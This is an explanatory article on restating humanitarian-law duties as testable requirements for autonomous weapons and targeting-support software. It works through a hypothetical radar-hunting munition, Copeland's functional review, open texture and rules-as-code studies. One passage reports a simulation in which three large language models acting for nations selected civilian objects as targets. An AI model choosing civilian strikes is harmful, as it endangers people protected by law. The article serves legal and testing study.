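# Turning legal compliance into testable requirements for AI decision systems

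## The legal duties, the systems and the vocabulary of testing

Armed forces use software to find, rank and sometimes attack targets, and public bodies use it to make decisions about people. Diplomats and legislators wrote the laws governing these activities for human decision-makers, in terms that require judgement, such as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm and the duty to take "feasible" precautions. Turning legal compliance into testable requirements means restating such duties as conditions that an engineer can build to and a tester can check.

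A court, or a commander before an attack, asks whether the civilian harm is excessive. A tester can't test for "excessive" harm until somebody supplies a condition that is either true or false when the system runs, such as "the system never fires outside the area its operator has marked". That condition is easy to check and is relevant to whether the harm is excessive, but it is hard to say how relevant.

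International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains the duties that are hardest to turn into testable requirements. Data protection law, which binds public bodies that automate decisions about people, raises the same difficulty in different terms.

### Three duties in attack

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Three of its duties matter for any system involved in choosing targets.

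Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic obligation, and Articles 50 to 52 define its terms. Under Article 50, a civilian is anyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a person can be a lawful target at noon and protected by evening. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank usually meets this test by its nature, but a hotel meets it only while it serves some military end, such as housing troops.

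Two provisions tell an attacker what to presume in cases of doubt. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and an attacker who doubts whether a school, a house or a place of worship is in military use must presume that it is not. These rules resemble default settings in software and are probably the most program-like sentences in the treaty, but neither gives a numerical threshold for how much doubt is enough.

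Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. An attack can therefore be unlawful because of how the weapon works, even if the commander intended to hit a legitimate target.

Proportionality applies once there is a lawful target. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker should expect incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker should have expected when deciding to attack, so neither heavy civilian casualties nor their absence settles whether the attack was lawful. The treaty does not specify how much military advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths.

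Article 57 adds precautions that the people running an attack must take. They must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If the attack may harm civilians, they must give effective advance warning unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that "feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances of the time, including both humanitarian and military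 considerations.

### Who has to comply

The treaty binds the states that have joined it. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025; the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, also binds states that never ratified the treaty. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) lists a rule of customary law beside the treaty articles for each of the three duties.

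Under this law, the duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and no part of the law is addressed to a machine. Bruun and colleagues treat it as well established, after ten years of talks among states, mostly in Geneva, that IHL applies to humans and not to machines. In 2022 they held a workshop in Stockholm with 27 legal experts, and all the participants agreed that autonomous weapons can add to human decisions on the use of force but cannot replace them.

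The law is less settled on how far a commander may rely on the machine. States seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the required judgements, and that there is a limit to this, but they disagree about where it lies. The ICRC holds that machines may perform technical tasks but that a human must determine whether the attack is lawful. Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must do it, so a machine that completed the analysis as well as a person would satisfy it. If they are right, a tester would need to examine the machine's own legal judgements.

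Under the prevailing view, a tester can check whether the people who use an AI system are able to meet their legal duties. It makes no sense to check whether the system itself obeys legal duties, because it has none.

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. For that reason, the ICRC argues that the user must assess, before activating the weapon, every strike it might make over the whole area and period in which it is active. That requires knowing what the weapon's sensors mistake for a target, how its performance changes at night or under jamming, and whether an operator can call it off in time. Tests supply these facts to the commander and, earlier, to the lawyers who review a new weapon under Article 36 of the Protocol. Excellent target-recognition scores do not legally justify sending a weapon over a crowded market,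 but a much cruder weapon with well-understood limits might be lawful against warships far out at sea.

### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a stored description of a type of target, such as its shape, radar signature or speed. The weapon doesn't have to use AI, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A more sophisticated current example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. A human supervisor can normally stop it, and its targets are military by nature. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service are likewise confined to places without civilians.

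A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, and a person makes the decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military to combine sensor data, detect threats and help with targeting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates tools that only assemble a picture of the battlefield from tools that suggest courses of action, and puts Maven in the second group. The three duties apply to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, but the tests differ. For an autonomous weapon, testers need to know what it will strike without human intervention. For a decision-support system, they also need to know what people do with its advice, especially when the advice is bad.

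Reports published in 2026 have made this urgent. In June a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that the swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was heading for a gas station but hit a wall, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report that draws on The New York Times. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target. Both accounts come from one side of the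 war, and the Bakhmut account rests largely on the word of a drone maker. It is also unclear whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station and "selected a target category, not a victim". If the software chose which tank to hit, the drone fits the definition. If the operators had fixed the target and the software only steered towards it, the drone may fall outside the definition, since the ICRC excludes systems that only navigate or lock on to a predefined target. In either case, the people who launched it had to judge beforehand whether the tanks were a military objective and what would happen to anyone nearby if the drone missed.

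### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and the distinction explains much of the trouble testers have with IHL. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, the legislator decides in advance what is allowed, and a radar gun can establish whether a driver broke it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which describes a quality of conduct and leaves the driver, and perhaps later a judge, to work out what that means on a particular road in particular weather.

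Rules are easy to apply, but they can allow careless conduct and prohibit harmless conduct. A speed limit might allow driving at 45 past a school at closing time, which can be careless, yet prohibit driving at 55 on an empty road at dawn, which may endanger nobody. Standards fit the individual case better, but two competent judges may disagree about how to apply them.

The law on weapons contains both. One of the conditions that keeps a weapon outside the ban in the Convention on Cluster Munitions is that it carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and an inspector can count them. "Excessive", "feasible" and "constant care" are standards. No measurement will by itself turn them into a pass mark, because somebody first has to choose one. Suppose an army decides that a weapon may fire only if its sensors detect no person within 200 metres of the target. A tester can work with that. The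 figure appears nowhere in Article 51, though, and it will misfire as the speed limit does. It will block some attacks that would have been lawful. It will also permit some that are not, for instance where the strike cuts the power to a hospital several kilometres away, since foreseeable indirect harm counts too. (Even a rule can leave cases unsettled, because legal words have what philosophers call open texture.)

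Bruun and colleagues report that workshop participants thought some IHL rules require judgements that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The ICRC is slightly more guarded, saying that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula", which leaves open whether they can be partly reduced to one. The ICRC itself wants states to adopt limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. A tester can check many such limits, and they reduce the range of situations a commander has to judge.

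### The testers' terms

Suppose an army wants a munition that circles over an area and attacks mobile air-defence radars, and its lawyers are worried about civilian trucks.

A *requirement* is a statement of what a system must do or be, written so that evidence can show whether the system meets it. "The munition shall distinguish civilian objects from military objectives" is a fair summary of the law but useless as a requirement, because it doesn't specify what evidence would show compliance. "Shown the 2,000 images of civilian trucks in the reference set, the recogniser shall label no more than ten as radars" is a requirement, whether or not ten is the right limit.

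The reference set, in which each image has an expected answer, is part of a *test suite*, the fixed collection of cases and expected results that testers use to check a system. They keep it fixed so that they can compare two versions of the recogniser, or recognisers from two competing suppliers, on the same cases.

*Verification* checks that the system meets its requirements, and *validation* checks that the requirements capture what is needed. If the limit is ten mislabelled trucks out of 2,000 and the recogniser mislabels seven, it passes verification on this point. Validation would check whether ten was a defensible limit, whether trucks photographed in one country in summer resemble the trucks where the army expects to fight, and whether trucks were the right thing to worry about, given that a civilian airport also has radars. An engineer can do the verification with a document and a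 test rig. Validating a requirement against a legal duty also takes a lawyer and someone who knows how soldiers will actually use the weapon.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a legal standard nobody can measure directly. The mislabelling rate is a proxy for distinction. Drinkall built another for decision-support software, the Civilian Target Rate, which records how far a model selects civilian objects as targets. It was tested in 90 simulated crises where three large language models acted for nations in conflict. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have overtaken all three, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that a proxy can separate one candidate from another. The rate's weakness is that somebody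 must first decide which targets count as civilian, and under Article 52 an object's status can change with its use.

That decision supplies the *ground truth*, the answer that testers treat as correct when they score a system's output. The answer may be easy to agree on for a photograph of a parked delivery truck. The ICRC gives a harder case, in which enemy soldiers have taken over utility trucks of the same shape as those in which civilians are fleeing. Careful labelling of the photograph cannot settle this case, because the answer depends on who is using the truck and what for. Judgements about excessive harm are even harder to agree on. Drinkall does not claim to score models against objectively correct responses, reasoning that strategic decisions in conflict rarely have a single right answer. Testers could still mark such cases against the majority view of a panel of military lawyers,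 but a pass would then mean only that the system agreed with the panel.

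## Breaking a legal rule into requirements

The example from here on is the hypothetical munition that hunts air-defence radars. An operator marks a square of 10 by 10 km, and the munition flies there and searches for up to 30 minutes for vehicle-mounted air-defence radars. If its sensor readings match the target profile, it dives on the vehicle and explodes. If it finds nothing, it disarms itself and comes down. The operator can call it off by radio.

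The ICRC considers some loitering munitions already in service to be autonomous weapons in this sense. It also argues that the principle of distinction limits such weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. A military radar is one of the easiest cases, because it is a military objective by nature and will almost certainly still be one half an hour later. If translating the law into requirements goes wrong for a radar, it will go worse for a hotel, whose legal status can change with its use.

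### From duty to requirement

The first step is to list what the system does. The munition navigates to the square, stays inside it, searches, compares readings with the profile, selects a vehicle, dives, detonates, responds to a recall signal and disarms itself when its time limit expires.

Next, the team marks the functions that engage a legal duty. Selecting a vehicle clearly does. Navigation does too, though less obviously, because a munition that drifts outside its square may strike where nobody has considered the civilians. The team therefore adds staying inside the square to the list.

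The lawyers then split each duty into elements. The duty in Article 57 to verify targets has three: who must verify, how much effort they must make (everything feasible), and what they must establish (that the target is a military objective). Article 52 divides the last element into an effective contribution to military action and a definite military advantage.

Someone has to name an observable fact for each element of the rule. Sensors can detect whether a vehicle carries an air-defence radar from the frequency and pulse pattern of its emissions and from the vehicle's shape. But they can't detect whether destroying it offers a definite advantage today, because that depends on, for example, whether the army plans to fly aircraft through the area, which only the commander's staff know. The nearest observable fact is a record in which the commander states the expected advantage. Many other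 elements of IHL also give sensors nothing to detect, so the system has to rely on a record of a person's judgement.

The next step is to set the measure and the threshold. The ICRC divides a weapon's performance into four parts: whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor detects what the profile calls for, whether the software and fuse respond correctly, and whether the strike lands where it should. Each part needs its own measure, because a perfect sensor will still lead the munition to a weather radar on a truck if the target profile wrongly includes it.

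A requirement that limits wrong strikes per attack must also define what counts as one attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that strikes several times carries out one attack or several. The ICRC considers each engagement a separate attack, beginning when a person activates the weapon. If an army allows one wrong strike per hundred attacks, a weapon that strikes ten times per flight could make about ten times as many wrong strikes under the ICRC's reading as it could if each flight counted as one attack.

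The law rarely supplies a threshold. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021), an article on legal standards for autonomous weapons, concludes that where no international standard exists, states must create their own by interpreting their obligations. The standard may vary by location, and would probably be higher in a city than in a remote, uninhabited area. According to the article, the performance of a person in the same position is a doubtful benchmark, because the conditions of war may be too varied and uncertain for anyone to determine whether a machine meets it.

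Finally, the team settles what evidence will count and who supplies it. According to Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the lawyers who review weapons don't have to be engineers, but they must understand the training process, the test results, the computer modelling and the technical specification. For this they depend on technical experts, and often on the company that built the weapon, which has an interest in the outcome. Buchan also warns that a good test record may be luck. Without a technical explanation of why a system can tell combatants from civilians, nobody knows whether it will keep doing so. For instance, if every radar vehicle in the training images stood on sand, the recogniser may have learned to detect sand instead of radar vehicles. A team that suspects this can ask for trials with radars on grass and delivery trucks on sand, which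 are better evidence than another thousand images like the originals.

### Copeland's functional review

Damian Copeland, a colonel and senior lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, has developed this kind of procedure furthest. In a 2024 post for the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, he starts from a gap in how states traditionally review weapons. Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, and whether its normal use would cause unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate effects. They don't normally assess distinction, proportionality and precautions in particular attacks, because those depend on the commander who uses the weapon. That division makes sense for a rifle, but less so when software performs part of the targeting.

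Copeland therefore adds a "functional review" of whatever the software does that targeting law regulates. It has eight elements:

1. Identify the IHL rules that govern the function.
2. Identify the standard of compliance the function must reach.
3. Describe the operational context.
4. Obtain technical and performance data.
5. Analyse the legal risk of the function in each context.
6. Determine how much human control legality requires.
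7. Confirm which people are responsible.
8. Identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that add legal risk.

Setting the standard before gathering performance data makes it harder for an army to find out what the weapon can do and then declare that to be enough. Copeland also wants testers to run the function through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, and expects that a system may perform lawfully in one and not in another. The radar-hunting munition, for example, might do well in open desert and badly beside a port, where civilian ships and harbour authorities run their own radars. The review would then produce a list of permitted conditions, which an engineer can turn into requirements.

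Its weak point is the second element, which requires a standard without specifying what it is. *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland, 2025) lists the standard needed to pass among the interpretive questions that autonomy raises. In 2024 the Australian Defence Force added the functional step to its revised guide to weapons review, for a trial of 12 to 24 months.

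Copeland would also start the review much earlier than most, with an "informative" stage in which lawyers tell designers what the law will require, and continue it after the weapon enters service. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change to the weapon or to the state's legal obligations. The early stage matters more for writing requirements, because once the munition is finished it may be too late for lawyers to ask for a recall link or a log that the designers left out.

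### Results, use and process

Requirements derived from law come in three kinds. *Result* requirements limit what the system does, for instance by capping the share of civilian vehicles it selects. *Use* requirements limit where, when or against what it operates. *Process* requirements oblige people to do something and leave evidence of it, such as a record that a named officer decided to launch.

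Requirements on results, such as a maximum error rate, are closest to what the law protects. A civilian driver cares whether the munition strikes the truck, not how the recogniser works. These requirements also leave engineers free to find the best way to meet them. But a measured error rate holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and measuring rare errors takes very many trials.

A limit on use holds however badly the recogniser performs. A munition that cannot leave its square can only strike something in those 100 square kilometres within that half hour, and a commander can find out roughly what is there. Limits on use can therefore partly make up for missing evidence about results. Buchan suggests that if the technical experts can't show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to confine it to defensive tasks or stable environments, or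 insist on direct human control throughout.

Process requirements cover the elements that no sensor can observe, and they produce records that investigators need afterwards. *Holding autonomy to account* leaves open whether those records must be good enough to support a criminal investigation or need only show who activated the system. Process requirements are limited because a log entry can prove that an officer pressed a button, but not that the officer thought about it.

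How much weight process deserves depends on an unresolved dispute about IHL. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, set out two readings. On the first, IHL is only about effects, so an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful, and requirements on results and use might be enough. On the second, IHL also requires human evaluation, so a weapon that never hit a civilian could still be used unlawfully. The report doesn't choose between them, but it concludes that lawful use requires the ability to foresee the weapon's effects, control its operation, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. Data on results help with foreseeing effects, limits on use help with control, and records help with tracing responsibility, which is a good reason to write all three kinds of requirement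 whichever reading is right.

### Treaties drafted to be tested

Treaties occasionally state testable requirements themselves. The Technical Annex to the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up mechanism that makes it inoperable, for example when a battery runs down. With the two mechanisms together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

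Of 1,000 activated mines, up to 100 may survive the first month, but only one may still be live at day 120. If 100 survive the first month and none of them destroys itself late, the back-up has to disable 99 of them. A manufacturer whose self-destruct mechanism fails only 2% of the time could use a back-up that fails 5% of the time, provided the same fault doesn't affect both. An engineer can design to these limits, and a tester knows what to count and when. The legal paragraph doesn't specify how many mines to test or in what soil and weather, so two honest laboratories could still disagree. States could defer compliance for older mines for up to nine years, which suggests that the negotiators were considering existing stockpiles as well as civilians.

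The same treaty contains the other two kinds of requirement and lets one kind substitute for another. An army may use anti-personnel mines that do not meet the self-destruct figures only if it lays them by hand inside a marked perimeter, protected by a fence or similar barrier and monitored by soldiers. The annex also sets a process requirement that armies record each minefield's location relative to at least two reference points, the type and number of mines, and the date and time of laying. The standards still apply. Article 3 repeats, nearly word for word, the ban on excessive civilian harm and the duty to take feasible precautions, so an army can use a mine that meets every figure in the annex and still break the law.

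The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) took a different route. Article 2(2)(c) of the convention contains no failure rate at all. It exempts a munition from the ban if it has all five of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each has a design that lets it detect and engage a single target object;
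- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check most of this on one specimen with a scale and a technical drawing, but checking the 120-day limit for mines requires a four-month field test.

Defining the rule by numbers and features makes it fit its purpose less closely. The clause gives that purpose as avoiding indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. A munition could have all five features and still leave duds, while one with submunitions of 3.9 kg that never failed would be illegal. The United Kingdom copied the clause, including the purpose, into a schedule to its legislation, *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). The corresponding definition in Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) keeps the numbers and features but omits the purpose.

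A submunition with the single-target feature detects and engages a target by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, which covers sensor-fused munitions. Yet in 2008 the negotiators treated that ability as a safeguard.

### Requirements for the example munition

The figures below for the radar-hunting munition are invented, because no treaty supplies them. The table traces each of four legal elements to a requirement and the evidence for it.

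| Legal element | Requirement | Kind | Evidence and supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target is a military objective (Article 52) | Of 1,000 civilian vehicles in the trial set, the munition selects no more than five | Results | The army's test centre runs the trials; intelligence officers confirm the expected answers |
| The weapon's effects stay within limits (Article 51) | The munition never begins a dive outside the square or after minute 30 | Use | The manufacturer supplies code and flight logs; the test centre repeats the flights under jamming |
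| Expected civilian harm is not excessive (Articles 51 and 57) | The munition does not arm until a named commander has recorded an assessment for this square and this half hour | Process | The unit supplies the assessment and the arming log; a legal adviser examines them |
| The attack stops if the target proves not to be military (Article 57) | The munition breaks off within two seconds of a recall signal in at least 99 of 100 trials | Results | The test centre times recalls at the edge of radio range |

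Engineers call this a traceability matrix, and they use it mainly to find gaps. This one has no entry for advance warning or for choosing the least harmful weapon, so the lawyers would have to add requirements for these duties or explain why they fall elsewhere. The entries also differ in how much of the law they capture. The recall requirement covers a machine that doesn't respond to a command, but not an operator who never notices that the target is wrong. The process requirement establishes that an assessment exists, but nothing in the table measures whether the harm would be excessive. Even the cap of five in 1,000 means little without an estimate of how many civilian vehicles are in the square.

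### A property that a legal test depends on

Sometimes lawyers already apply a test without having named the fact behind it. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (June 2026), Saito, Godsoe and Phan claim that this is true of the test for when a civilian hacker is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian's act must either cause the harm in one step or be an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". If a hacker gives an AI system an objective, launches it and walks away, and the system spends two days choosing what to attack and how, it is unclear whether the operation was concrete when the hacker acted.

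Saito and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how much the person specified at launch, which they call goal-specification granularity. They propose five levels. At level 1, the person specifies the target, the method and every step. At level 2, the person specifies the target and a class of methods, at level 3 only the target, and at level 4 a class or scope of targets. At level 5, the person states only an objective, such as disrupting the fuel distribution of a military logistics network. An assessor determines the level from the instructions alone and ignores what the system did later. The existing test is easy to apply at levels 1 and 2, becomes contestable at levels 3 and 4, and has nothing concrete to apply to at level 5. According to the paper, no current tool for governing AI logs this property, though companies that host AI agents could.

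The proposal has practical limits, most of which Saito and colleagues acknowledge. A hacker who runs the system on a home computer leaves no log with any company, and a determined one could disguise a vague objective as a series of specific instructions. The levels are also hard to assign. The paper assigns level 5 to a hacker who named one particular logistics provider, but another assessor might well choose level 4. None of the five levels quite fits the radar-hunting munition, whose operator fixes the method completely but specifies the target only by class.

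The underlying question still applies to weapons, and it leaves the status of the Zaporizhzhia drone unclear. For the example munition, the army could require a launch record containing the target types, the square and the duration exactly as the operator entered them.

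## Handling legal words that have no fixed boundary

The example munition may strike only vehicle-mounted air-defence radars. That phrase is enough to decide whether most vehicles count as targets. But an army might run a truck-mounted radar that guides civilian airliners all day and tracks hostile aircraft when they appear, and the lawyers who approved the phrase may never have thought about such a truck. Unclear cases like this can arise for almost any legal word that refers to things in the world, however carefully somebody defined it.

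### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this property open texture in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*. He was writing about scientific statements, not law, and one of his examples was gold. Chemists have clear tests for gold, but suppose a substance passes all of them and also gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition doesn't settle whether the substance is gold, because the people who wrote it never imagined this possibility. They can add a clause about radiation, but it won't cover other cases they haven't imagined.

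The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up a similar problem in a 1958 essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it's less clear whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he adopted Waismann's term, "open texture", and gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the penumbra. Legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they also haven't decided what they want in the ones they don't foresee. If a child brings an electric toy car to the park and the legislature never chose between quiet and the child's enjoyment, on Hart's view the judge has to choose.

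Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, had already answered the earlier essay in 1958 with the example of a truck. Some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet it is hard to believe that the town council meant to ban it. Fuller concluded that even the apparently clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. A defender of Hart can answer that the truck is clearly a vehicle and that the judge has a good reason to make an exception. Testers don't need to settle that dispute, but they do need the example. A retired radar truck on a plinth outside a museum matches the shape in the munition's target profile, and if the museum switches the radar on for visitors, it may match the emissions too. The recogniser would identify the object correctly, but the strike could still be unlawful.

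Court decisions can narrow the penumbra. Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain how in *Closing the Loop*, using the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle because its motor makes it fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that this matters more than the fact that people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat a fast motorised scooter as a vehicle too. It must also rule that a child's tricycle is not a vehicle, because the tricycle is only for fun. It can still decide either way about an ambulance, because no earlier court has weighed an emergency. As rulings accumulate, fewer cases remain open. This works well in areas such as tax, where courts decide many disputes. Courts have examined few individual targeting decisions, so engineers who work on weapons get much less help from precedent.

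Legal words can also be unclear through vagueness, ambiguity or deliberate delegation, and the remedies differ. "Near a hospital" is vague because it refers to distance without setting a limit, and an army can fix this by choosing a figure such as 500 metres. Waismann noted that more exact rules remove vagueness but not open texture, because a word with no borderline cases now can acquire some later. An order that permits strikes on "trucks and trailers with military markings" is ambiguous because the markings requirement could apply to both or only to the trailers. The remedy is to ask the person who wrote the order or, for an old text, to look for evidence of what the drafters meant.

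Delegation is different because legislators left the word open on purpose, so that somebody could judge each case once the facts were known. For example, the people who plan an attack decide what is "feasible." A programmer who replaces that word with a number takes over a decision the law gave to the planners, even if the number is sensible.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit seems to have no borderline cases. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how well programmers could automate its enforcement in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented in 2013. According to the Practical Ethics blog post *Strict-ish liability?*, they gave 52 programmers the recorded speed of a car over an hour-long commute and asked each to independently write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

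Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the participants were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers compiled the speed limits along the route by hand. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

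The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor took one reading a second and the driver spent ten minutes of the hour above the limit, the strictest program would issue 600 tickets and the most lenient would issue none.

The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, whether its length mattered, and whether to tolerate small excesses. They were not arguing about what "speed" or "limit" meant. Police officers commonly ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, and some tolerance is practical because on hilly roads the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it. Officers had always settled such matters on the spot, so no legislature had needed to write them down. Some students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued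 far more tickets than a human officer would.

Students without legal training probably disagree more than a professional team would, so the spread is a poor estimate of what a police force would get from its contractors. But professionals would face the same cause of disagreement. The researchers concluded that interpretations will vary widely unless the legislature or the police draft a software specification and test rigorously against it.

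The counting problem comes up again with the munition. One of its requirements allows it to select no more than five of 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the recogniser classifies what its camera sees ten times a second, it classifies a truck that stays in view for a minute 600 times. Suppose it labels the truck a radar once. A supplier would like to record one error in 600, but the munition has still selected a civilian truck. The requirement has to specify that errors are counted per vehicle and that a single selection counts as an error for that vehicle.

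### Coders who encode the same statute

While the speed-limit experiment measured what programs did, researchers in "rules as code", a field that turns legislation into a form computers can execute, have measured whether coders given the same law write the same rules. They had coders encode sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 in a formal logic designed for rules with exceptions. The coders first defined atoms, the smallest statements that can be true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then joined them into if-then rules.

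*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports one such experiment and compares it with an earlier Australian one. In the earlier experiment, three coders first worked alone, then agreed in a joint session on a set of atoms, and then encoded other sections separately. In the 2025 experiment, eight law students in Dhaka worked in two groups of four. The researchers trained them to split sentences into subject, predicate and object, monitored them while they encoded the first sections, and then left each group to encode the rest independently. The table gives the agreement between coders or groups. For the last column, the researchers also adjusted for differences of form, for instance by counting two rules as the same if only their wording differed.

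| Coders and conditions | Same atoms | Same rules | Same rules after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three coders, alone | 4.27% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on atoms | 57.64% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Two groups of students, independently | 46.83% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Two groups of students, monitored | 88.9% | 86.7% | about 97% |

The zero in the first row overstates the disagreement, because two coders who read a section identically can still name their atoms differently, or write one long rule where the other writes two short ones. The last column removes much of the effect of these differences, but coders who wrote their rules without supervision still agreed on fewer than four rules in ten.

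The improvement under monitoring is encouraging, but at least two things besides better method could explain it. The same research team monitored both groups, so the groups may have converged on the team's reading. Part of the gain may also come from easier law. In both experiments, the coders had no help with the "fair dealing" exceptions, which permit copying for purposes such as research or news reporting if the dealing is fair. They had help with the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it, which contain fewer words like "fair". The samples are also tiny, and according to the 2025 paper, the earlier coders were experienced and were native speakers of English, while the students were neither. High agreement also doesn't establish that the rules are correct, because two groups can make the same mistake.

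### What happens to the open word

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the problem of open terms because it puts a settled rule and an open one into the same task. The researchers gave fifteen teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code listing debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. The extract covers debts from fraud, domestic support such as alimony, and certain education debts, unless repaying the education debts would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams had one or two programmers, and six had a programmer and a law student. Each team built a web tool that questioned a user and advised whether the extract applied.

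Courts agree that each type of debt needs separate treatment. Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools stopped when a user reported owing child support, without checking for student loans. Several teams thought a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school. Some scholars advise governments to automate only clear, determinate law, but this result suggests the advice is not enough by itself.

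"Undue hardship" is deliberately open-ended, and US courts apply two tests to it. Most appeals courts require debtors to prove that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The others use a more lenient test that lets judges weigh all relevant circumstances. None of the nine teams made up only of programmers recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six passed it to the user more or less verbatim, leaving bankrupt users to interpret it. Two copied a definition from disability law that concerns employers. One left the phrase out and treated all education debt as impossible to cancel through bankruptcy.

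All six teams with a law student noticed the problem. Five read the courts' tests strictly so that the program could apply them, and the sixth referred the user to an attorney. Escher and colleagues warn against generalising from students working for an afternoon to companies with large budgets and years of experience. The direction of the error is still informative. The law students knew that the word had no fixed boundary, but they gave it one because they thought a computer needed clear rules, and this put debtors at a disadvantage.

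In a weapon, the same pressure might widen the range of targets. "Emits on an air-defence frequency" is much easier to program than "makes an effective contribution to military action", but it also covers a museum radar that makes no such contribution.

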